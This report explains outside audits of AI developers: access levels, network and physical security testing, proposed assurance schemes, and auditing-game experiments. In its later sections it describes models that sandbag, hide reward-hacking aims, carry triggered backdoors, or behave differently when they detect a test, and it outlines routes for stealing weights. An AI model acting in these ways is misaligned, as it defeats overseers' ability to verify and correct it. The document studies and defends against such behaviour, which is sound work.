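# On-site and network access for audits of AI systems

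## What an AI audit tests and what access means

An AI audit is a check by outsiders on an AI system and the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures a system, or the organisation behind it, against a standard. The definition also requires auditors to work from "deep, secure access to non-public information". Testing a chatbot through its public website may reveal a good deal, but it is not an audit under this definition.

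In this report, "auditor" means any outside tester of AI, including those often called "evaluators", and "developer" means the company under audit. Much of the other vocabulary comes from computer security, where companies have for decades paid outsiders to attack their networks.

### Five things an auditor can test

Dunmore AI, an invented developer, has trained a large language model that customers pay to use through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The model runs on machines that Dunmore rents in another company's data centre. Dunmore first tries out new versions on staging servers, which are used to test software before release and which it keeps with a cloud provider. Its staff work in a leased office.

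The model is a trained neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers (the weights). The system surrounds the model and consists of the standing instructions that Dunmore places ahead of every conversation, the filters that block some requests and answers, the tools the model may use, and the customer logins. The network is the machines and connections that all this runs on, including the staging servers and the storage that holds the weights. The premises are the office and the data centre. The organisation is the people, with their rules, decisions and records.

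| Object of the test | A claim Dunmore might make | Access the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It cannot reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack | Queries to a version without filters; for more confidence, the weights and internal states |
| System | The filters in the tested version are the ones customers get | Queries to the live product, and its current settings |
| Network | Nobody can reach the stored weights from the internet | A list of addresses and permission to scan and attack them |
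| Premises | A stranger without a badge cannot get to a machine that holds the weights | Permission to try, at the office and at the data centre |
| Organisation | Managers followed the company's own release rules for the latest model | Decision records and interviews with staff |

Auditors can infer little about one row from a good result in another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the risk of the whole from one part. In their security example, a company runs a well-engineered public API, with authentication, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leaves its weight storage comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run them without any of the filters, a risk that an accurate audit of the API alone would miss. The same error can occur over time, when a developer relaxes a filter after the audit, or across products, when auditors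 examine the flagship but not an internal version with wider permissions.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems are models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that an attacker goes for whichever part is weakest. Yet red teams, the people who simulate attackers, tend to specialise in either AI or conventional software. In a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones, they report that no AI paper described a scanning stage and no conventional paper described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are, however, an imperfect guide to what teams do in private.

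### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for access to a model come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains how they apply to AI.

With **black-box access**, an auditor chooses inputs, sends them to the system and examines the outputs. Any paying customer of Dunmore has this access, though an auditor may get it earlier than customers do, or with the filters off.

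**Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the model's internals. This might include the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer).

**White-box access** is full access to the model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output, so an auditor can use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave, whereas a black-box tester has to rely on trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, which can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in its ordinary behaviour.

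**Outside-the-box access** covers everything relevant to the model except the model itself, including documentation, source code, training data, internal test results and staff. Brundage and colleagues' list also includes board minutes, escalation threads and walkthroughs in which an auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. This kind of access is separate from the black-to-white scale, on which each grade includes the one before. An auditor could have Dunmore's weights without knowing how the company trained them, and could not find out by querying the model whether the release committee ever met.

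Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, it allows every other technique that white-box access allows. The ban on copying appeals to developers whose main fear is theft.

Writers use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning under white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* classes a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow it as an occasional extra within black-box access. Brundage and colleagues are not quite consistent in their own usage, since the lowest of their four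 AI Assurance Levels, which are proposed grades of audit, pairs "black-box" access with chain-of-thought outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no view inside the model. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of what the auditor could see and change, because they can't learn this from a label such as "grey-box access" alone.

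The length of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the depth of model access, the information that comes with it, and the time allowed. They describe that time as ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Depending on the claim being tested, a week with the weights and no documentation may be less useful than a month of queries with good documentation.

A hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun shows how access affects what investigators can learn about an incident. A financial firm's AI assistant, which runs on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has logs and prompts, so it can look for a corrupted document or a malicious instruction in the material that the assistant read. The model's provider can examine the training data for poisoning.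 A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause, with much less confidence. The two researchers add that real access is often less complete than any label suggests. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the standing instructions.

Outside observation is still useful even with inside access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss.

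### From scanning a network to breaking in

The standard descriptions of security testing for networks and buildings are older and do not concern AI. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues wrote *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) for US federal agencies, on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its definitions apply to an AI developer with little adjustment, since model weights are also held on servers.

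The least intrusive method is examination, which involves reading policies, settings and logs and usually has no effect on the machines. Testing involves hands-on work with the machines, and some kinds are more intrusive than others.

In a **vulnerability scan**, an automated tool sends traffic to a range of addresses, records which machines answer and which services they offer, identifies the software versions and compares them with a database of known flaws. The scan is quick, but it misses machines that are switched off, and from outside the network it reaches only what the firewall lets through. It often reports flaws that do not exist. It also rates each flaw separately, so two flaws may get low ratings even when an attacker could combine them to get in.

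A **credentialed scan** logs in to each machine, often as an administrator, and reads what software is installed and how it is configured. An ordinary scan of one of Dunmore's staging servers from outside might identify the web server and its version. With a login, the scanner can also find missing updates and bad settings in software that doesn't respond to network requests. The drawback is that the auditor, or the auditor's tool, then holds administrator credentials.

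In a **penetration test**, testers try to exploit the flaws. Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with testers returning from attack to discovery because each foothold lets them see more of the network. At Dunmore, a tester might exploit an out-of-date application on a staging server, find a stored password there, and use it to open the storage that holds the weights. A scan would have flagged the application as a possible problem, but the penetration test establishes what an attacker could reach through it.

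Such tests differ in where they start and who knows about them. An external test starts from the internet with little inside knowledge, while an internal test starts behind the firewall with an ordinary employee's access or sometimes more. The IT staff know about an overt test, but only senior management knows about a covert one. A covert test therefore checks whether the staff notice and respond, but it is a poor way to compile a full list of flaws.

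In a **physical security test**, the tester tries to get past locks, badge readers or guards, typically to reach particular machines. This is often part of a penetration test, because someone who walks into an office may be able to plug a device into the network from behind the firewall. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes the practice, and the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(3) Facility Penetration Testing* allows both announced and unannounced attempts.

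A test is intrusive if it can change, slow or stop the system it examines, or expose data held there. A test's name is an unreliable guide to whether it is intrusive. Scarfone and colleagues warn that any direct contact with a system could halt it unexpectedly. Even a routine scan uses bandwidth, and some scans crash older machines. Many scanners also include denial-of-service tests, which try to overwhelm a machine, but careful testers turn these off. Cracking a stolen list of scrambled passwords on a separate computer doesn't disturb the network, but it is still intrusive because it exposes the passwords.

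Testers can reduce the danger by working at night or on duplicates of the live machines. However, a test that avoids every risky technique will miss what those techniques would have found, and attackers do not limit themselves in this way. The most aggressive test is also not always the most informative. According to the NIST guide, testing is less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration.

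Brundage and colleagues judge that conventional penetration testing is mature and widely adopted, but that assessment of AI-specific matters, such as protections for model weights, is far less developed. Dunmore could readily find a competent firm to test its staging servers, but it would have more trouble finding one that can say whether its weights are adequately protected against a determined thief.

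### Entering a building and inspecting hardware

"Physical testing" can mean a physical security test or a hardware inspection. A physical security test checks whether an intruder could get in, and the staff at the entrance usually should not know it is under way. In a hardware inspection, inspectors examine chips, cabling or machines on site, with the operator's knowledge, to find out what equipment is there, how it is connected and whether anyone has tampered with it.

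Suppose Dunmore states that it has 2,000 AI chips in the rented hall and no others. A tester who slips past the guard at midnight has found a weakness in the hall's security but has not checked that number. Checking it requires letting someone in with a list and enough time to count the chips, and the count will reveal almost nothing about the locks.

For their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose short-notice inspections of facilities and destructive testing of sample hardware to detect tampering. The inspectors may arrive unexpectedly, but they identify themselves and enter openly. In January 2026, the same group considered audits at this level infeasible for the time being.

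Inspection can also mean walking through a facility to find machines that a network scan missed because they were off or disconnected, as Scarfone and colleagues mention.

### What Dunmore does not own

Dunmore can provide its weights, documents and API itself, but further access involves other companies. The data centre's operator controls the doors, guards and cameras, and other customers' machines may stand in the same hall. On the staging servers, Dunmore controls the software it installed, but the cloud provider owns the physical machines and the underlying network, and may share them among many customers. At the office, the lobby and lifts belong to the landlord, as does the lock on the street door, so a tester who picks it is attacking the landlord's property.

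A client's list of public addresses may include some that the client isn't responsible for. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to confirm responsibility for each one, for instance from public registration records. They give a similar warning about wireless equipment, because a scan that tries to connect to every device in range may reach a neighbour's device or a visitor's phone. So Dunmore may sincerely agree to a test of "our infrastructure" and still leave it unclear who has to sign for parts of it.

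### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of the writing on auditor access consists of proposals. These show what informed people think an audit should involve, and sometimes why, but not whether the method works or whether any developer would accept it. Controlled experiments give better evidence of whether a method works. They can establish that testers with deeper access found more flaws, but only for the models and kinds of flaws studied, and results may differ when auditors test a commercial system under a deadline.

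Statutes and court cases determine what a tester may lawfully do in a given jurisdiction. Contracts and published testing rules record what the parties agreed to, which can differ from what they did. A pilot shows that an arrangement worked at least once, usually between willing partners. Precedents from banking and nuclear inspection show that some industries can operate under intrusive outside inspection, but AI developers may not be similar enough for the comparison to hold.

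Where no counts exist, the numbers in expert risk assessments are informed judgements. Incident reports are solid evidence that something can go wrong but poor evidence of how often it does, because companies don't disclose many of their failures and few people write up tests that went smoothly.

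## Proposals for how much access an audit needs

### The case against relying on queries

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, developers of the leading AI models gave outside auditors little more than query access, sometimes with a short summary of the model. Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needed more. Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied on the EU's draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

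Testers can query a language model with only a tiny share of the prompts it accepts, so they choose the ones they expect to matter. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in Dunmore's model that makes it misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The answers to ten thousand ordinary queries will probably all look fine. Testers can therefore prove that a fault exists by finding one bad answer, but they cannot prove that there is none, however many good answers they get.

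Queries pass through both the filters and the model, so an auditor may not know which one produced a refusal. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

Casper and colleagues list ten techniques for testing a model directly. Black-box access permits four of them, and white-box access permits all ten. One of the six that black-box access does not permit is the latent-space attack, in which the tester alters the model's activations instead of its input to find what would make it misbehave. Even black-box testers often rely on white-box access to another model. Researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private, by using the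 gradients of an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal states represent, could in principle give evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's activations can also train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the activations probably don't represent the user's politics, so the model has little information it could use to pander.

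Outside-the-box access saves auditors time and helps them decide where to look. Working out the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, unless the developer shares its own code. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested can test something else. Some faults are also easier to find in the training data than in the model. For example, researchers who examined widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

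Casper and colleagues, in their survey of methods, concede that interpretability tools are imperfect, that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly, and that some black-box attacks on language models rival white-box ones. Experiments, rather than a longer list of techniques, are needed to show how many more faults an auditor would find by using them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

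Two years later, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels for deciding how much access a particular audit needs. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favourable or not. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust from the developer. All four levels are meant to catch mistakes, and the upper two are also meant to catch deliberate deception.

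| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

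Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures and give no breakdown. They expect automation to lower costs over time, but think auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for their tests.

**AAL-1** covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought, see the raw scores it gives to each possible next word, and switch its filters on and off. The company supplies an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and signed statements about matters such as training. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, spends a limited time trying to break the safeguards, and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. These checks should reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, as well as glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They will miss abilities that take skill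 to elicit, differences between the documents and daily practice, and anything the company chooses to hide. Brundage and colleagues say that METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out one of the first audits at this level when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

At **AAL-2**, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They get grey-box access to several systems, samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, decision records, and records of how the company allocated its computing power. They also interview safety, security, policy and product staff, and repeat some of the company's tests. They look for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests) and use statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one customers get. Auditors at this level can detect negligence, cherry-picked results and basic security failures, but not problems outside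 their samples, a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

At **AAL-3**, auditors have white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system, process or decision. They stay for years, review large decisions as the company makes them, and run automated monitoring that should detect changes to models. They also check the company's computing power against the uses it reports, which should expose a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. The auditors should detect most concealment, but they still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that nobody tampered with the hardware before it arrived.

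**AAL-4** is modeled on arms control. The auditors assume that the company will take every opportunity to cheat. Several independently selected teams work from tamper-evident logs and from cryptographic evidence, produced by the chips themselves, of what the machines are running. They also inspect sites, test hardware, offer rewards to whistleblowers and try to fool their own verification tools. They should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs. The remaining risks are an evasion technique that nobody has thought of and an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

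Auditors get access to networks and buildings mainly at the higher levels of this scale. Brundage and colleagues do not separately list firewall records, vulnerability scans or penetration tests of the developer's network. The closest equivalent at AAL-2 is the sample of logs and computing records, which mostly cover training and testing rather than traffic in and out of the network. An AAL-3 auditor, who can examine any system and has to verify all the important security procedures directly, could insist on traffic records or a scan. Unannounced visits to facilities appear only at AAL-4. An auditor who wants to scan Dunmore's staging servers during an AAL-2 audit would therefore have to negotiate for it. The developer could also hire penetration testers under a separate contract, and Brundage and colleagues would then want the lead auditor to see the results.

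They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer (one whose systems are at most a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their accounts of what each level would detect are forecasts, because as of January 2026 there had been only a few audits at AAL-1 and none at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

### The readiness dates since January 2026

The date for AAL-2 has passed. At the start of 2026, the deepest outside assessments that Brundage and colleagues knew of had involved API testing, chain-of-thought access, versions of the model without refusals, some private documents and attestations, and a single staff interview. In May, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* that evaluators still needed developers to give them several kinds of AAL-2 access, including a view of activations. In September,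 GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* said that third-party evaluations had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

AAL-2 was therefore not common practice by mid-2026. The forecast was about when such audits would be feasible, and it depended on investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods, so this does not quite refute it. AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing, was preparing pilots, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*.

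Developments at the top of the scale have been more surprising. GovAI reports that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting embedded assessments, which would give outside evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. It urges companies to begin now, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors as a low-technology way to provide the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires, since US regulators already use them at large financial institutions and nuclear plants. But GovAI's starting list covers three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and model alignment. An embedded assessment of those areas could begin before early 2027 and still fall well short of AAL-3, which also requires a full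 account of computing power and authority over everything else.

### Three levels for testing the model

Charnock and colleagues proposed a narrower scheme, covering only evaluations of dangerous abilities, in the same month as the AALs. Their labels, AL1 to AL3, are easily confused with AAL-1 to AAL-4.

At AL1, an evaluator has black-box access before release to the model, earlier versions of it and versions without safety training, and can read the chain of thought. The developer describes its safeguards, lists topics it left out of the training data, and says whether its own tests gave conflicting results. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of output words, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the company's test methods. AL3 adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues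 suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result.

The scheme is also an interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The Code does mention best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. Following the Code, they set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. Even the lowest level therefore allows more time than some recent evaluations did. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

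They consider AL2 clearly achievable. For AL3, they note that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They also argue that one kind of access can't simply replace another. For example, an evaluator with the entire training set but only black-box access would still struggle to find a backdoor, and an evaluator with only a week to work could make little use of a large archive of documents. They acknowledge that they relied on public information about current access and that others may read the Code differently.

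### When the model can recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives a newer reason for looking inside them. Recent models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently in each. If a model behaves better during tests, black-box results will be too favorable.

A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it suspects it is being tested, and a tester can measure how this suspicion affects its behavior by editing that text. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An ordinary API user cannot edit the model's reasoning.

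A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words, so reading the chain of thought alone would have missed most of it.

Apollo Research asks for at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to activations. Some developers can also suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, so that it behaves as if its situation were real, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Its general rule is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can demonstrate that the outside evaluators do not need it.

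The o3 figures are good evidence that somebody should look inside the model, but they do not establish that it has to be an outsider, since Anthropic did its own analysis and published the result. Whether an outsider is needed depends on how far one trusts a company to investigate itself. Apollo also tells evaluators to assume that awareness materially affects every black-box result, which is more than its figures support, because the size of the effect may vary greatly between models and tests. The argument applies to claims about how a model would behave, not to security controls such as firewalls, although the people who run those controls might act differently if they suspected an audit.

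### Who decides what is sufficient

Developers have argued for giving auditors less access. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the approaches of the Forum's member AI companies and calls for assessments that are "fit-for-purpose". An outside assessor may confirm the company's own work, test the model by independent methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. Confirming a result may require the original prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model. Independent testing usually requires more time with the model itself, but may be possible with a representative version and existing documents. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, targeted confirmation may be enough. In every case, the Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect the training data and weights.

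This is close to the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that people get only the access their task requires. An auditor could lose or misuse any additional login or document, or remember what it contained and take that knowledge to a rival company. Supervising auditors also takes staff time. Supporters of deeper access accept the principle too. Charnock and colleagues recommend least-privilege accounts that expire automatically, and Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportional to the scope of the audit and the assurance sought.

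The proposals differ on who judges what access a task requires. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors at the depth the developers think is most likely to be informative. This leaves the decision to the party with the most to lose from a bad result, often before anyone knows where the problems are. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can formally comply with a narrow scope while leaving serious risks unexamined. They would let auditors widen the scope as they learn more, send disputes to independent mediators, and have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Apollo's parity rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer.

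Published standards have not settled how much access an audit needs. The Code refers to "appropriate" access, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues observe that neither document specifies when a particular kind of access becomes necessary.

A second disagreement is about whether an audit needs to detect deception by the company. An auditor who can assume that the company is honest, and only wants to catch its mistakes, can learn much of what they need from documents and a sample of repeated tests. These are much less useful if the company might be hiding something, because it would also have chosen the documents. The Frontier Model Forum itself acknowledges that documentation describes how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they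 work in operation.

These proposals rest on argument and expert judgement. Nobody has audited the same developer at two assurance levels and compared the findings, so nobody has measured what an extra million dollars or an extra degree of access would add. The proposals are also not independent of one another. Stephen Casper is an author of the 2024 paper, both January 2026 schemes and GovAI's paper, while Apollo wrote its piece with AVERI, where Brundage works. Evaluators would benefit from wider access and developers from narrower access, so both sides have a stake in the question. The argument about queries is the strongest part of the case because it rests on logic as much as on experience. The detection lists and prices attached to each level are much less certain.

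### One claim at each level

Suppose Dunmore claims that "the weights cannot be copied out of the cluster", meaning the group of linked machines in its rented hall. Black-box access lets an auditor check one minor route for copying them. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who analyses the word probabilities an API returns can work out details such as the model's size, so the auditor can test how much Dunmore's API reveals. A clean result doesn't rule out copying from the storage system or the backups, or by administrators.

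White-box access to the model hardly helps, because the auditor could study every weight and still not know whether the firewall would stop someone from sending them elsewhere. At AL3 the auditor would also see Dunmore's internal access rules for employees, but would not test whether the machines enforce them. Giving the auditor a copy of the weights would also create another place from which a thief could take them.

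The AALs do better because they cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss this claim, but the access and limits they list imply roughly the following.

| Level | Evidence available at Dunmore | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Signed statements, a few documents, brief interviews | Dunmore says it has controls against copying, and its documents show no glaring gap |
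| AAL-2 | Security documents, past incidents, sampled logs, interviews with security staff | The controls that the auditor sampled were working at the time |
| AAL-3 | Any storage setting, account or traffic record; scans and penetration tests; years of monitoring | The auditor found no open route, and monitoring would probably detect a copy |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced visits, several independent teams | A copy would very probably come to light quickly, even if Dunmore tried to hide it |

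No row in the table justifies a claim that something "cannot" happen. Brundage and colleagues accept that no verification system offers an absolute guarantee. They give the example of someone carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, a small act that is very hard to rule out.

The claim is far easier to disprove than to prove. A penetration tester can disprove it by getting a dummy file out of the weight storage, perhaps within an afternoon, whatever the level of the wider audit. If the tester fails, that shows only that one team did not manage it in the time allowed, and a government's hackers might still succeed.

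Dunmore would do better to make a claim that an auditor can test, such as that a skilled team with an ordinary employee's login could not move a file of that size out of the cluster within two weeks without setting off an alarm. To test this, the auditor needs the login, a map of the network, a dummy file, and permission from Dunmore and any other owners of the equipment to attack it. Dunmore can keep the real weights, gradients, training data and board minutes private.

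## Experiments on what more access lets auditors find

To measure how much access helps auditors, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can count hits, misses and false alarms, which nobody can do with a commercial model whose flaws are unknown.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

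Many later auditing games borrow from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in the scoring to get high scores instead of doing the task well, and then trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the aim (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed was the only one limited to API access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) contrast it with a successful team that had both the weights and the training data.

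This result fits the argument that black-box access is insufficient, but it comes from one model and only one team without inside access. Another API-only team might have happened on a better idea. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from access to the weights and how much from access to the training data.

An AI agent later played the same game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it succeeded 13% of the time and tended to stick to its early guesses. Its developers then ran many agents in parallel with the same access and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

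### Models that hide what they can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game about detecting sandbagging. In the game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The other three did not sandbag, though two had distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

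In the first phase, this team had 160 person-hours and access to the weights. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but the rules barred it from training the models or using gradients. It classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not one of the honest models.

Better use of the activations would have helped somewhat. The team's probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception, correctly flagged a sandbagging model on many tests. But they also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

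In the second phase, the team got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct demonstration, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team also became less suspicious of one honest model. However, it wrongly stopped suspecting Oak, so its final score was two out of five, slightly worse than guessing. The team had run out of time before it could train Oak on the one kind of test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis indicated that this training would probably have exposed the sandbagging.

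The team's improvement from one correct answer to two is too small to attribute to fine-tuning, especially since the team also had 80 more hours with models it already knew. There is better evidence for the effect of the training itself. Training on one demonstration from the relevant test always restored a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method for removing possible sandbagging before a test, but are more cautious about using it for detection.

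Anthropic had more success in a blind test of its own audit procedure, with models that made no effort to hide. It trained three models to sabotage the company and mixed them with two benign ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researcher identified all five correctly within two hours. An automated agent had first generated about 2,100 test conversations, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts that were easy to miss among thousands of others. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

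An auditor who received only the agent's report would therefore probably have missed two of the three saboteurs, so auditors have good reason to ask for raw transcripts as well as summaries. However, the researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so an outsider with less practice might have been slower.

### AI auditors with different tools

A team of people can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of people so they could repeat the same audit with different tools.

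Researchers trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in total. An auditing agent could always chat with its target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an additional tool. It audited each model 16 times per set-up and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

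With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One lets the auditor write the opening words of the model's answer, another has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the third has it continue a piece of plain text. They helped only when a second AI model produced many varied prompts for them. When the agent operated them itself, it did no better than with chat.

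White-box tools had mixed results. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training against confessing, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

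Some tools hurt the agent's performance by wasting its limited budget. One white-box tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The altered model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent spent time investigating them. The agent's success rate with this tool was 22.3%. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but failed to understand it. One tool showed internal features related to the format of programming problems, which strongly suggested that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

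Results also varied greatly between behaviours. In one group of models, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with one white-box tool, 14 with another, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped it detect that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But the agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits when it could make the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

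Better tools may change the ranking. *AuditBench* reported success rates of about 35% to 39% for the honesty tool on models trained with documents. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported about 83% to 91% on the same groups for a new version, compared with 42% to 44% for an agent without it. The new version performs about as well as the best black-box tool did on those models. Both versions need the same access to activations, so the earlier white-box results partly reflected the quality of the tools.

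Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods did better than white-box tools. They trained models to use a secret (a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they knew it. Writing the start of the model's answer to a direct question let an AI auditor guess the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools usually beat the baseline too, but by less. A model may not need to use the secret internally to refuse a direct question, in which case its activations contain little for the auditor to find.

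In these two studies, "black-box" access includes more than a customer gets. Cywiński and colleagues note that their black-box methods include options that standard APIs lack, such as having the model complete a half-written user message. An auditor might have to ask Dunmore to enable these options on its model, but would not need the weights.

### Reading the training data

Access to the training data made a larger difference in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a malicious customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers made eight harmful models by known methods and five benign ones. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times in each set-up and gave it a risk score. The table shows the share of audits in which harmful models scored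 above a threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of benign models.

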